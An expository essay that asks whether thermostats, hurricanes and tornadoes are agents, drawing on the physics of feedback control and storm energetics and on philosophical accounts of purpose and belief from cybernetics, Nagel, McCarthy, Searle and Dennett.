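# Are thermostats, hurricanes and tornados agents? Information-theoretic and causal criteria

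## The three systems and the question asked about them

An agent here is a system that acts towards goals. A person walking to the kitchen for a glass of water is an agent, and on most views so is a dog digging for a bone, but a stone rolling downhill is not. Philosophers and scientists have proposed many definitions to capture this difference. Some mention beliefs and intentions. Others refer only to a thing's organisation or its responses to its surroundings, so one can apply them to a cell, a machine or the weather as readily as to a person.

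The more abstract definitions of agency seem too broad. A thermostat corrects every departure from a set temperature, and a hurricane sustains itself by drawing heat from the sea. If acting towards a goal means holding steady against disturbance, or keeping oneself in existence, then one or both should count as agents, but hardly anyone thinks they should. Kagan, Earp and colleagues (2025) treat the thermostat as the classic example in *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency*, noting that some accounts would count a sufficiently complex one as an agent, though most people would not want to. A tornado resembles a small hurricane, but it depends on a parent storm in a way that makes it a separate test.

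### The thermostat

A thermostat has a sensor, a set point and a switch. The sensor measures the room's temperature, and the set point is the target temperature, usually the number on the dial. The switch turns the heater on when the room is too cold and off when it is warm enough. According to the University of Exeter's *Types of Feedback Control*, almost all domestic thermostats use this on-off scheme, the simplest form of control. Engineers call the principle negative feedback because a deviation in one direction triggers a change in the opposite direction.

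A switch that flipped exactly at the set point would chatter, clicking on and off as noise in the sensor nudged the reading back and forth. Designers therefore add a dead band around the set point, within which the switch stays where it last was. *Relay Control*, a set of course notes on heaters, gives the rule precisely. Write T for the measured temperature, S for the set point and d for the distance from the set point to either edge of the band. Then, at each time step:

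- if T ≤ S − d, the heater runs at maximum power;
- if T ≥ S + d, the heater runs at minimum power, which is normally zero;
- otherwise, the heater does whatever it did at the previous step.

For home heating, d is typically between half a degree and one degree Fahrenheit. If a thermostat has a set point of 68°F and a d of one degree, the heater comes on when the room cools to 67°F and runs until the room reaches 69°F. At 68°F the heater may be on or off, depending on which of these two thresholds the temperature crossed last, so the thermostat has one bit of memory. The room's temperature swings more widely than this range because the hot heating element keeps giving off heat after the switch cuts the power.

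A person chooses a thermostat's set point, and the thermostat's survival does not depend on reaching it. If the boiler breaks, the thermostat can keep signaling for heat in a freezing house for years and still work.

### The hurricane

A hurricane is a rotating tropical storm whose strongest sustained winds exceed 32 metres per second, about 72 miles an hour. *Hurricanes* (Emanuel, 2006) puts the width of the core at many tens to hundreds of kilometres, with the fastest winds usually between 5 and 100 kilometres from the centre. The storm lasts for days, sometimes longer than a week. It works as a heat engine, taking in heat where it is warm, giving off heat where it is cold, and turning part of the difference into motion.

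In a hurricane, air spirals inward over the ocean towards the low pressure at the centre, turning faster as it gets closer. It picks up water vapour evaporating from the sea, which carries a large amount of energy. Near the centre the air rises through the eyewall, a ring of tall cloud, where the vapour condenses into droplets and releases its heat. This keeps the core warm and the pressure beneath it low. The air then flows out at the top, some 12 kilometres up, where it is very cold. Lower pressure at the surface strengthens the wind, and stronger wind speeds up evaporation, so the cycle repeats with more energy. This is positive feedback, in which a change produces more of the same change. Emanuel (1991) described the dependence of heat transfer on wind as the principal feedback that allows hurricanes to develop.

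Left to itself such a loop would run away. Friction with the sea surface stops it, because friction grows faster than the supply of heat. If v is the wind speed and E measures how far the sea and the air above it are from equilibrium, heat comes out of the sea in proportion to v × E, while friction uses up the energy of the wind in proportion to v³. Doubling the wind doubles the heat intake and multiplies the losses by eight. The heat that friction generates also returns to the engine as extra input. In a steady storm, power generated equals power lost, and with the physical constants left out the balance is

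v³ = [(Ts − To) / Ts] × (vE + v³),

where Ts is the absolute temperature of the sea, To that of the outflow at the top, and the fraction in square brackets the greatest efficiency any heat engine can reach between those temperatures. Solving for the wind gives

v² = [(Ts − To) / To] × E.

Emanuel reports that this formula gives a good upper bound on the winds of real hurricanes, most of which fall short of it.

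Near its maximum wind speed, the storm behaves a little like a thermostat. *On the Role of Surface Fluxes and WISHE in Tropical Cyclone Intensification* (Zhang and Emanuel, 2016) gives an approximate equation in which the wind V strengthens at a rate proportional to Vmax² − V², where Vmax is the maximum the conditions allow. The wind therefore rises when it is below Vmax and falls when it is above, and a graph of its approach to Vmax can look like a graph of a room warming up. But no part of the storm measures the wind and compares it with a stored value of Vmax. Vmax is the wind speed at which the storm's energy gains and losses cancel, given the sea, the air and the temperature aloft.

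Estimates of a hurricane's power differ enormously depending on whether they count all the heat released by condensation or only the energy that maintains the winds. In *How much energy does a hurricane release?*, an explainer for the US weather and ocean agency NOAA, Landsea considers an average storm that drops 1.5 centimetres of rain a day over a circle 665 kilometres in radius. Condensing that much water releases about 6 × 10¹⁴ watts, or 200 times the world's electrical generating capacity. Most of this energy goes into lifting air, and one part in 400, about 1.5 × 10¹² watts, maintains the winds. In *The power of a hurricane*, Emanuel calls the wind figure more meaningful and estimates it at 3 × 10¹² watts for an average Atlantic hurricane, assuming somewhat stronger winds.

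When a hurricane crosses onto land, it loses about half its wind speed in the first 24 hours, according to the US National Hurricane Center. Rough ground slows the wind at once, but Landsea and Aberson's *Doesn't the friction over land kill tropical cyclones?* attributes the storm's decline to the loss of the ocean's heat and moisture, not to friction. Its evidence includes Hurricane Andrew, whose peak winds dropped by about a third as it crossed the Everglades and neighbouring swamps of southern Florida. The ground there was very wet, and an early computer simulation had suggested that a storm might even strengthen over such terrain. Cold water weakens a storm as land does, and the storm's own winds can churn up cold water from below. The Government of Canada's *When tropical cyclones die* adds another cause of decline, strong vertical wind shear, which is a change of wind with height.

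A hurricane, like a candle flame, is what physicists call a dissipative structure, an organised pattern that exists only while energy flows through it. In the Earth's atmosphere, a hurricane usually cannot form without an earlier disturbance, but once it has formed, its own winds bring in the heat that sustains it. This tempts people to group hurricanes with living things. The computer scientist Abbott, in *Emergence Explained*, explicitly allows for natural autonomous entities that are neither biological nor social.

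### The tornado

A tornado is a violently rotating column of air that touches both the ground and a storm cloud. It is far smaller and shorter-lived than a hurricane. According to NOAA's *The Online Tornado FAQ*, tornadoes last from several seconds to more than an hour, with most lasting under ten minutes, and travel about three and a half miles on average.

The most destructive tornadoes come from supercells, thunderstorms with a rotating updraft called a mesocyclone. NOAA's *Types of Tornadoes* explains that the rotation can begin when winds at two heights blow at different speeds or in different directions. Closer to the ground, gusts of rising and sinking air can also create spin. UCAR's *How Tornadoes Form* explains that the spinning air speeds up as it moves towards its axis, like a figure skater pulling in her arms, and that the storm's rising air can tilt it upright. Most thunderstorms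 never produce a tornado, even in favourable conditions, and NOAA's *Tornado Basics* states that scientists do not fully understand why some do.

To keep going, a tornado needs unstable air and a larger source of rotation, and both come from the storm around it. Observers have watched many tornadoes die out when cold air flowing out of a thunderstorm wrapped around the mesocyclone, the storm's larger rotating circulation, and weakened it. A hurricane depends on a warm sea but extracts the heat with its own winds, whereas a tornado depends on another organised circulation and generally dies out when that circulation weakens.

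The boundary between a tornado and its parent storm is not always clear. Meteorologists disagree, for example, about how to separate the huge El Reno tornado of 2013 from the mesocyclone and the damaging winds around it. This complicates testing a tornado for agency, because the test requires first deciding which air belongs to the system.

### Causing, aiming and experiencing

NOAA's list of common questions includes one about the purpose of a tornado. NOAA answers, in what it calls an oversimplification, that a vortex is the most efficient way to move air between parts of the atmosphere on its scale, and then wonders why some thunderstorms "require a tornado's assistance". Presumably no meteorologist takes this literally, but it shows how readily people describe weather in terms of purpose, and how easily they can confuse three separate questions: whether a thing causes effects, whether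 it acts towards goals, and whether it has experiences.

In the causal sense, anything that has an effect is an agent, so agents are "virtually everywhere", as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* puts it. Acid is an agent because it dissolves metal, and wind is an agent of erosion. Thermostats, hurricanes and tornados are also agents in this sense, so it is of no use for distinguishing them from people or dogs.

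Acting towards goals is a narrower notion. The standard theory in philosophy ties agency to intentional action, which it explains by the agent's desires, beliefs and intentions. On this theory, a thermostat would be an agent only if it had beliefs and desires, and most people would conclude that it is not one. But the theory seems too demanding for simple organisms, which seem to act on their own account without having mental representations of the world. Many philosophers therefore accept more basic kinds of agency. A definition that drops beliefs and desires to include bacteria, however, needs some other criterion to exclude thermostats and storms.

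Whether a system has experiences is a separate question from whether it has goals. In his *Commentary on Dan Lloyd, "What is it Like to Be a Net?"*, the philosopher David Chalmers judged it "just possible" that there is something it is like to be a thermostat. According to *Consciousness as a Biological Phenomenon*, his book *The Conscious Mind* allowed that a thermostat might have experience but denied that it thinks or wants anything. Goals without experience seem at least as easy to imagine.

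The distinction between goals and experience matters for moral status, meaning whether a thing's welfare should count with us. Some accounts tie moral status to agency, on the grounds that things can go well or badly for a being with its own goals. On these accounts, a definition of agency that includes thermostats implies that thermostats have moral status, and its defender must either accept this or require more than agency. Other accounts consider only experience. SelfAwarePatterns' *Consciousness and moral status* (2020), a blog post about one of Chalmers's talks, describes him as defending the view that any conscious being has moral status, against the narrower view that only beings capable of feelings such as pleasure and pain do. On either view, showing that a hurricane has goals would not tell us how to treat it. Kagan and colleagues are similarly cautious. They would describe two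 systems with the same informational properties in the same words, without concluding that the two deserve the same moral treatment.

### Information, intervention and structure

Several definitions of agency rely on mutual information, a measure of how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. Imagine a room that is cold half the time and warm half the time, with a heater that is on exactly when the room is cold. Someone outside the room has two equally likely possibilities to choose between, which is one bit of uncertainty. A glance at the heater removes all of it, so the room and the heater share one bit of mutual information. If a coin toss worked the switch instead, the glance would reveal nothing and the figure would be zero. For cases in between there is a general formula,

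I(X;Y) = Σ p(x,y) log₂ [ p(x,y) / (p(x) p(y)) ],

which compares how often each pair of states occurs with how often it would occur if the two variables had nothing to do with each other. A faulty switch that puts the heater in the right state nine times out of ten, in cold and warm rooms alike, gives 0.9 × log₂ 1.8 + 0.1 × log₂ 0.2, or about 0.53 bits.

If we add an indicator lamp that lights whenever the switch is on, the lamp and the heater always match, so they too share one bit. But someone who already knows the switch's position learns nothing more about the heater from the lamp. The conditional mutual information between lamp and heater given the switch, meaning the information they share once the switch's position is known, is zero.

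We can't tell from these numbers what would happen if someone unscrewed the lamp. The heater would carry on as before, because the lamp has no effect on it. A causal graph records such facts with arrows from causes to effects, here one from the switch to the heater and one from the switch to the lamp. We test an arrow by intervening, which means setting a variable from outside and seeing what else changes. *Agency from a causal perspective* uses the example of a Mr Jones, who decides whether to turn on his sprinkler. Turning it on makes his grass greener, but painting the grass green will not turn on the sprinkler. Causal arrows therefore have a direction, unlike mutual information, which is symmetric. A causal graph can also represent feedback if we give each variable a time. For example, the temperature now affects the heater now, which affects the temperature a minute later.

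One can also intervene on the rule that connects two variables, as Zhang and Emanuel did with simulated hurricanes. They let the wind blow at any speed, but capped the speed that the model used to calculate heat flow from the sea, so wind above the cap brought in no extra heat. In a simulation of Hurricane Edouard, a real storm of 2014, a cap of 5 metres per second left almost no storm, whereas the uncapped version reached category 3, as the actual hurricane had. Their simplified theory predicts a smaller effect under ideal conditions, where a cap at one eighth of the storm's potential wind speed would halve its final strength. They conclude that the feedback between wind and heat is important but not strictly necessary for a storm to intensify. Records of winds and temperatures in an undisturbed storm could not have established this causal finding so directly.

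A structural criterion for agency is stated in terms of a system's organisation, statistics or causal relations, not in terms of kinds of thing, such as "living" or "artificial". Adding "and is not a thermostat" would be ad hoc, because the clause would serve only to exclude an unwanted case. Kagan and colleagues, for example, sort systems into three groups: those that react without memory, those that have memory but follow fixed rules, and those whose rules change as a result of their own activity. They hold that only systems in the third group can be agents, but don't claim that all of them are. Thermostats fail this test, although the paper puts them in two different groups. It lists "classical on/off thermostats" as memoryless and "Bang Bang thermostats" as having memory, even though "bang-bang" is an ordinary engineering name for on-off control. The reason may be that some thermostats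 have a dead band, a range of temperatures in which the switch keeps its last position, which requires memory.

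## Goal-directedness as feedback control

The modern case for treating machines like the thermostat as goal-directed dates from the Second World War. Pickering's *The Birth of Cybernetics* recounts how the mathematician Norbert Wiener and Julian Bigelow worked on an anti-aircraft predictor, a device to forecast where an enemy plane would be when a shell arrived. With the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth, they developed ideas from this work into a general theory of purpose. The short text that set it out became a founding text of cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines.

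### Purpose without a mind

Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943), in *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, classify behaviour by what goes into an object and what comes out, ignoring its inner workings. They make four divisions, each within a class that the previous one marked off:

- Behaviour is active if the object itself supplies the energy for its output. It is passive if the energy comes straight from the input, as when someone throws a stone, or stays outside the object throughout, as when a bird soars on the wind.
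- Active behaviour is purposeful if it "may be interpreted as directed to the attainment of a goal". A goal is a final condition in which the object stands in a definite relation to another object or event.
- Purposeful behaviour is teleological if signals from the goal modify it along the way. A snake's strike at a frog is purposeful but not teleological, because it is over too quickly for the snake to correct it.
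- Teleological behaviour is predictive if it anticipates where the goal will be. An amoeba just follows whatever attracts it, while a cat runs to where the mouse is going.

Machines fall into several of these classes. A roulette wheel is purposeless by design. A clock serves a purpose, but its hands do not move towards any final condition. Rosenblueth and colleagues call machines that do move towards one, such as a target-seeking torpedo, intrinsically purposeful.

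The signals from the goal work by negative feedback. At each moment, the difference between the object's present state and the goal, called the error, controls what the object does next. Positive feedback doesn't count because it adds to the input without correcting the error. The definition also avoids an old worry about teleology, that a future goal would have to act backwards in time, because the error exists in the present and an ordinary mechanism can respond to it.

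The 1943 paper never mentions thermostats, although the philosopher R. B. Perry had used one as an example in a very similar account in 1917. Its definitions nonetheless yield an argument that covers them:

1. Behaviour is purposeful if the object supplies the energy for it and we can interpret it as directed at a final condition.
2. Purposeful behaviour is teleological if the error controls it in such a way as to reduce the error.
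3. A thermostat and its heater together supply heat to a room, and we can interpret the switching as directed at the temperature on the dial.
4. The difference between the room's temperature and the dial controls the switching, in the direction that reduces the difference.
5. Therefore the behaviour of the thermostat and heater is purposeful and teleological.

This conclusion is about purpose. Extending it to agency requires the further premise that whatever behaves teleologically acts towards goals in the sense that makes something an agent. The 1943 paper doesn't assert this premise, but it is hard to deny if one defines agents as systems that act towards goals and accepts this account of goals.

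The third premise depends on where we draw the system's boundary. The thermostat alone is a sensor and a switch, and the energy it controls comes from the heater. By the 1943 definitions its behaviour is therefore passive, like the bird's soaring, and so can't be purposeful. The behaviour is active only if we count the heater as part of the system.

Whether purpose always needs feedback is less clear. Rosenblueth and colleagues suggest that it does, yet they also count some behaviour without feedback as purposeful, such as a snake's strike. The biologist Ernst Mayr thought feedback was not essential. According to *Goal Attributions in Biology* (Okasha, 2022), he held that feedback makes a process more precise, but that a process is goal-directed because an evolved programme guides it. His view doesn't affect the argument about the thermostat, which requires only that feedback be sufficient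 for purpose.

### Taylor's objections

In *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness*, the philosopher Richard Taylor (1950) attacked the 1943 paper's definitions. He pointed out that a perfectly still object counts as behaving if the things around it move, because the paper defines behaviour as any change of an entity with respect to its surroundings. He also objected that the paper defines a goal through a "correlation" with another object but never explains the word. Ordinarily, "correlation" means only that two things stand in some mutual relation. In that sense, even a stone that rolls to the foot of a hill has a goal, since it ends up in a definite spatial relation to the hill.

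Taylor's more damaging objection was that we can't easily identify an inanimate thing's goal without tacitly relying on human purposes. A thermostat keeps a room near 68°F, but it also clicks, burns fuel and wears out its contacts. We call 68°F the goal because someone wanted the room at that temperature. On this view, the purpose belongs to the user, as it does with a hammer.

A defender of the feedback account can reply that the mechanism determines which variable a system regulates, whatever anyone wants. A heating system with a thermostat, for example, corrects disturbances to the room's temperature but not rises in the fuel bill. But this doesn't show that the regulated temperature is the thermostat's own goal rather than only the householder's.

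A goal may also not exist. Someone can search a kitchen purposefully for matches when there are none in the house. There are then no matches to send signals, and no final condition in which the searcher stands in some relation to them. A thermostat can be in a similar position if someone sets the dial to 90°F in a house that the boiler can only heat to 75°F. One can reply that the set point is a setting inside the device, so there is still an error to act on. That reply works for the thermostat, but it makes the goal part of the object's inner workings, which the 1943 method was meant to leave out.

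In *Purposeful and Non-Purposeful Behavior*, Rosenblueth and Wiener replied to Taylor's many objections to their paper. *The Engineering of Purpose*, a history of feedback devices, quotes an example from the reply, in which a car follows a man along a road in order to run him down. Rosenblueth and Wiener ask what important difference it would make to the analysis of the car's behaviour if mechanical sense organs and controls replaced the human driver. It might make no difference to predicting the car's path. But if the car drove itself, the police would look for whoever had installed the controls, so the example also supports the opposing view.

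### Nagel's independence condition

Even if feedback systems have goals of their own, a definition based on behaviour could include far too much. The philosopher Ernest Nagel identified plasticity and persistence as the two marks of goal-directed behaviour. Behaviour is plastic if the system can reach the goal by different routes or from different starting points, and persistent if the system adjusts when pushed off course. His example was the water content of blood, which stays at about 90 per cent because the kidneys remove water and the muscles release it as needed.

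A marble in a bowl has both marks of goal-directedness, since it rolls to the bottom from any side and rolls back if nudged. Bedau, in *Goal-directed systems and the good*, calls this the equilibrium problem: many systems that return to a resting state pass the tests for having a goal, although nobody thinks they have one. Nagel saw that if they all counted as goal-directed, the term would apply to nearly every process and distinguish nothing.

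He therefore added that the variables involved must be independent. Within certain limits, any value of one must be compatible with any value of the others at the same moment. Suppose a marble of mass m sits a small distance x from the bottom of a round bowl of radius R. The force pushing it back is approximately

F = −mgx / R,

where g is the acceleration due to gravity. Once we fix x, we have fixed F, and no other combination can occur. A room and its heater have more freedom. The room may be cold with the heater on, cold with it off, warm with it on or warm with it off. Physics allows all four combinations, and the thermostat's wiring makes two of them usual.

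Nagel also used the example of the Watt governor, a pair of spinning arms that spread as a steam engine speeds up, reducing its steam supply. If we unhitch the governor, any engine speed is compatible with any spread of the arms. Nagel held that if a law of nature connected the speed and the spread, the engine would no longer count as goal-directed. Suppes (2012) explains in *Reflections on Ernest Nagel's 1977 Dewey Lectures* that this condition concerns laws we know, so a verdict may change as physics improves. Nagel accepted this. Before Newton, for example, people took falling bodies and rising smoke to be goal-directed.

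Bedau tries several readings of the condition and finds fault with each. If any two independent variables will do, a pendulum hung from a rubber band whose length changes with the local temperature meets the condition. If there must be two independent restoring forces, a pendulum with a steel bob and a magnet underneath meets it. Neither change gives the pendulum a goal. Nagel's later version allows a link between the disturbance and the response, provided that the system's own structure creates it. But a bowl's structure also creates such a link. If the bowl is smashed, nothing pushes a displaced marble back towards the centre, just as an unhitched governor no longer slows its engine.

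This last counterexample is strong, but the bowl still differs from the thermostat. We can switch a heater on by hand in a warm room and leave the room, the heater and the sensor intact. The bowl has no part we can override in this way, because the force on the marble follows from its position and the bowl's shape. To change that force, we have to tilt the bowl, alter its shape or bring in something else. A defender of Nagel could therefore require a compensating variable that responds to the error and that we can disconnect from the error without destroying either. Bedau's magnet would fail this test because it pulls all the time, but a magnet that a sensor switched on whenever the bob moved would pass. A pendulum with such a magnet works like a thermostat, so it is no longer obvious that it has no goal.

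### Perturbing the three systems

Suppose an open window cools a room from 68°F to 65°F. The thermostat's set point is 68°F, with a dead band of one degree on either side, so the heater comes on and runs until the room reaches 69°F. After that, the temperature goes back to cycling around the set point. The dial sets the temperature the room returns to, and the heater compensates for the lost heat. If the sun instead warms the room to 71°F, the thermostat can only leave the heater off while heat leaks out through the walls. On a hot enough day, the room won't return to 68°F.

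A room can recover from the same cooling without a thermostat. If a heater stuck at constant power keeps the room 30 degrees warmer than the outside air, and it is 38°F outside, the room settles at 68°F. If the room cools to 65°F, it warms up again, because a cooler room loses heat more slowly. A graph of this recovery could look much like one for a room with a thermostat. But if the outside temperature drops to 28°F, the room with the stuck heater settles at 58°F, while the thermostat keeps its room near 68°F by running the heater for about a third more of the time, since the room must now stay 40 degrees warmer than the outside.

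Returning to an equilibrium differs from control, but watching a system recover from one disturbance isn't enough to tell them apart. We have to change the conditions that set the resting value and see whether anything compensates. Even then the difference may be one of degree, because a marble in a very steep bowl hardly moves when the bowl tilts. Disconnecting the response from the error is more informative. If we cut the thermostat's wire, the heater still works, but the room's temperature drifts with the weather.

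Nobody can experimentally reset a hurricane's central pressure, so we have to predict the storm's response from theory. If something raises the pressure at the centre of a mature storm by 10 millibars, the wind weakens because the pressure difference driving it has shrunk. Friction falls off faster than the heat supply as the wind slows, so the supply now exceeds the losses. If the storm keeps its structure, the wind picks up and the pressure falls again. If something lowers the pressure instead, the wind strengthens, friction exceeds the heat supply, and the storm weakens. In both cases the wind returns towards Vmax, the speed at which gains and losses balance, and the pressure returns towards the corresponding value.

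But Vmax itself depends on the surroundings. It varies with the square root of E, the measure of how far the sea and the air are from equilibrium, so if the storm moves to a place where E is half as large, Vmax falls by about 29 per cent. The storm then settles at a weaker wind and, like the room with the stuck heater, has nothing that acts to restore the old value. It also fails Nagel's condition, because wind over a warm sea evaporates water by a law of nature. Zhang and Emanuel cut the link between wind and heat in a simulation by changing the physics, but a real storm has no part, like a thermostat's wire, that could be disconnected to do the same.

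A hurricane also fails the 1943 definition if we are strict about what counts as an error. The storm's main feedback loop is positive, so it doesn't correct errors. Friction does oppose the wind, and Taylor suggested more loosely that negative feedback is present whenever the effects of an object's behaviour indirectly act back on the object to oppose that behaviour. A hurricane arguably meets this criterion. But Rosenblueth and colleagues require that the margin of error relative to a goal control the behaviour, and friction depends on the wind's speed, not on how far that speed is from Vmax.

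If something slows a tornado's rotation, the tornado may recover as long as its parent storm keeps drawing in and lifting spinning air, which speeds up as it moves towards the axis. How fast the tornado ends up spinning depends on what the storm supplies and on drag at the ground. If cold outflow has already weakened the mesocyclone, the tornado will probably die. The tornado's slowing doesn't cause the storm to supply more spinning air. Most tornadoes last under ten minutes, and the storm changes around them in that time, so many may have no steady rotation to return to.

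### Guidance by a larger field

In *Agency as Internal Control*, Babcock and McShea treat even a rock falling down a well as goal-directed, though only minimally, which is a result Nagel tried to avoid. Their field theory keeps Nagel's two marks of goal-directedness, persistence and plasticity, and explains them by a larger structure, or field, that surrounds a system and guides it. For example, a dung beetle leaving a dung pile keeps its course by polarised light in the sky. Beetles fitted with headshields that blocked their view of the sky could not navigate away from the pile. The beetle needs its eyes, brain and legs, but the information about which way to go is in the light rather than in any of them. Because the light extends far beyond the beetle, it can still guide the beetle after a detour.

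A system is an agent only if the field that guides it is mainly inside it. If a rip current carries a swimmer out to sea, her movement is goal-directed, but the current guides it. If she swims out to get away from noisy children, she acts as an agent, because her own wants guide her. Babcock and McShea suggest that these wants are large patterns of neural activity, which direct the smaller centres that control her muscles. The more such levels a system contains, the more agency it tends to have.

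By this standard a hurricane has some agency. The warm air rising off the ocean guides the storm from outside, and in that respect the storm is no more an agent than the rock. But once an eye and eyewall form, Babcock and McShea argue, the much larger rotating flow directs them, so the storm directs parts of itself. This is hard to accept as it stands, because the eyewall seems to direct the flow just as much. Condensation in the eyewall keeps the core warm and the pressure low, and the low pressure drives the rotation.

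The same reasoning gives a tornado little agency, because the parent storm guides it from outside. But some tornadoes contain smaller circling vortices, which should count towards their agency, just as the eyewall counts towards a hurricane's. A thermostat's agency depends on where we draw the system's boundary. Its guiding field is presumably the air around the sensor, which is outside the system if the system is only the box on the wall. Including the room puts the field inside and makes the heated room slightly agential. But the air can't be the only source of guidance, because turning the dial changes the temperature the room settles at without first changing the air around the sensor.

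Field theory also uses a much weaker notion of control than negative feedback. A controls B if changes in A are reliably reflected in B, whether or not any error is being corrected. Babcock and McShea conclude that a bacterium wandering without a food gradient to guide it has more agency than one swimming towards food, although the wandering one will starve. They regard this as a virtue of the theory. The theory treats weather and organisms alike, so it is not ad hoc. But it does not distinguish control from equilibrium, and so it loses the feedback theorist's reason for denying that a hurricane has goals.

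### What feedback cannot exclude

A strict feedback criterion excludes hurricanes and tornadoes because they have no separable response to an error. The exclusion is principled, since marbles and simple pendulums fail for the same reason. But the thermostat passes, and tightening the criterion is unlikely to help. For instance, requiring prediction would exclude the amoeba but still admit a thermostat that used a weather forecast.

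Bedau thinks no condition of this kind could be sufficient, because goal-directedness depends partly on value. If an animal kept its balance with an organ built like a marble in a bowl, the marble would move exactly as it does in an ordinary bowl, but it would be part of a goal-directed system because its movement is good for the animal. Water sustains the vortex in a draining bath, but the vortex has no interests for the water to serve, and presumably neither does a tornado. Bedau also counts benefits to users, so a thermostat qualifies as goal-directed, as does a steam engine with a governor, whose steady running is good for the people who use it.

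Excluding the thermostat requires a different criterion. One possible criterion, from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, is whether attributing beliefs and desires to a system is the best way to predict what it does. Another is where the system's standards of success come from. López-Díaz and Gershenson note in *A Matter of Time* (2026) that a flame, a hurricane, a thermostat and a cell can all show stable behaviour, but that the norms governing their persistence have different origins. The thermostat's norm comes from its user or designer. If someone turns the dial from 68°F to 60°F, the thermostat will hold the room at the new temperature just as reliably, and nothing in the feedback loop makes either setting better for the thermostat.

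## Beliefs and desires as the best prediction of behaviour

We can correctly predict that a heater is about to come on by saying that its thermostat "thinks" the room is cold and "wants" it warmer. Some philosophers and computer scientists hold that having beliefs and desires is nothing more than being predictable in this way on a large enough scale. Their view suggests that a system is an agent if attributing beliefs and desires to it is the best way to predict what it does. We can apply this criterion without looking for a feedback loop.

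### Three beliefs and a goal

In *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines*, the computer scientist McCarthy (1979) argued that even a simple thermostat has beliefs. His example is a thermostat that turns the heat on when the room is a degree below the setting and off when it is a degree above. He ascribes three possible beliefs to it, "The room is too cold", "The room is too hot" and "The room is OK", and one goal, that the room should be OK. On his account, the thermostat sends a message to the furnace when it believes the room is too cold or too hot. He ascribes to it no beliefs about whether the heat is on or about its own beliefs.

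McCarthy's argument has three premises:

1. We ascribe beliefs and goals to people in order to express what we know about their state.
2. Ascribing them to a machine is legitimate if this expresses the same information about the machine as it would about a person.
3. The three beliefs and the goal do this for the thermostat, because they match its states and account for its messages to the furnace.

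He adds rules for judging a set of ascribed beliefs as a whole. The set should be as consistent as possible and change sensibly as new information arrives, and the machine should mostly do what it believes will achieve its goals. A smaller set of beliefs is better if it explains the same behaviour. This last rule excludes stones, because they do nothing that a belief could help to explain. Hurricanes are harder to rule out because they move and change.

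McCarthy admits that the benefit is modest, since engineers understand thermostats without mentioning beliefs. He thinks ascribing beliefs is more useful for thinking about thermostats in general, because the same three beliefs fit them all even though they measure temperature by different mechanisms. It can also help to find faults. When the upstairs of his house became too hot, he wondered whether the upstairs thermostat mistakenly believed it was cold there, or the furnace's thermostat mistakenly believed the water was too cold. Neither was mistaken, and the system couldn't turn off the hot water because a valve had stuck.

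*Minds, Brains, and Programs* (Searle, 1980) argues against the claim that a computer with the right program literally has a mind. Searle took McCarthy's attribution of beliefs to thermostats as a sign that this view was badly mistaken. He argued that a science of the mind must be able to distinguish things that have minds from things that don't, and that the difference must be intrinsic to the things themselves. Otherwise anyone could choose to treat people as mindless and hurricanes as having minds. For Searle, the study of the mind starts from the fact that people have beliefs and thermostats don't, so a theory that implies otherwise is false.

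Searle acknowledges that he asserts this without argument, but he adds that real beliefs can be strong or weak, anxious or secure, and that "that hunk of metal on the wall" is not a candidate for such beliefs. He says we talk as if it had them because our tools are extensions of our purposes, so we naturally describe them in terms that apply to us. He rejects McCarthy's second premise because he thinks a description can be natural and convenient without being literally true.

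In a short draft reply, *Comments on Searle's "Minds, Brains and Programs"* (1980), McCarthy denied that he had ascribed beliefs to telephones and light switches. He would ascribe beliefs to a system only where this best expresses what someone knows about it. For example, we might tell a child that holding a candle under the thermostat will fool it into thinking the room is too hot. McCarthy compares including thermostats to including 0 and 1 among the numbers, though nobody needs arithmetic to deal with an empty set. This answers the charge that he sees minds everywhere, but it doesn't give Searle an intrinsic difference between systems that have beliefs and systems that don't. The best way to express someone's knowledge depends on what that person knows, and an engineer may have no use for the explanation that suits a child.

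### The intentional stance

In *True Believers*, Dennett (1981) tried to make it an objective matter whether a system has beliefs, while keeping the link to prediction. He distinguishes three ways to predict what something will do. From the physical stance, we use its material make-up and the laws of physics. From the design stance, we assume that it will work as designed, as when we expect an alarm clock to ring at the time set. From the intentional stance, we treat it as rational, work out what it ought to believe and want in its situation, and predict that it will act on those beliefs to get what it wants. Dennett holds that a system has beliefs if the intentional stance reliably predicts much of its behaviour, and that having beliefs involves nothing more. How well the stance predicts is a matter of fact, even though we can choose whether to adopt it.

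Dennett argues that his criterion does not count everything as an agent. A lectern behaves exactly as if it believed it stood at the centre of the civilised world and wanted to stay there. But according to Dennett, the intentional stance gives us no new power to predict the lectern's behaviour, because we already knew it would do nothing and chose its beliefs to fit.

A harder objection, which Dennett credits to the philosopher Robert Nozick, involves Martians who can predict our every movement from physics alone. They could predict us without attributing beliefs and desires to us, just as an engineer can predict a thermostat without attributing any to it. Dennett replies that the Martians would still miss a real pattern. In his example, a Mrs Gardner answers the telephone and repeats what she hears, which is that her husband will be home within the hour, with his boss, and will pick up some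 wine. Someone who overhears her can predict that a car will soon arrive carrying two people and a bottle. A Martian could make the same prediction by tracking particles through every junction on the way. But unless he saw the husband as having beliefs and desires, he wouldn't see that many different sequences of movements would have led to the same result.

Dennett thinks the intentional stance works a little even for lightning, though perhaps for the wrong reasons. An electrician once told him that lightning always wants the best way to ground but sometimes gets tricked into taking a second-best path, so giving it a better path can protect a water pump. For weather in general, Dennett's view is that we take the physical stance, according to *Dennett's Ark* in the London Review of Books.

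Dennett calls the thermostat about as degenerate a case of an intentional system as could hold our attention. It has no concept of heat or of a boiler. Connected to other equipment, the same mechanism could control the water level in a tank or the speed of a train. We should therefore credit it only with a belief that something is too F or too G, where the letters stand for whatever it happens to be connected to. His argument from there runs as follows:

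1. What a system's internal states are about depends on how they regulate its behaviour and how they connect it to the world.
2. A simple thermostat has so few connections that its states could equally well be about temperature, water or speed. Only the boiler actually attached to it settles which.
3. Each added connection reduces the number of other settings in which the system would work. Suppose we let the thermostat see people shivering, tell it that Winnipeg is cold in December and have it buy its own fuel. It would then be very hard to use for controlling a train.
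4. With enough connections, only one interpretation remains in practice, though never in principle. We then say that the system has beliefs about heat and about this very room.
5. No single addition turns a system without representations of the world into one that has them.
6. Therefore the difference between a thermostat and a person is one of degree, though the degree is enormous.

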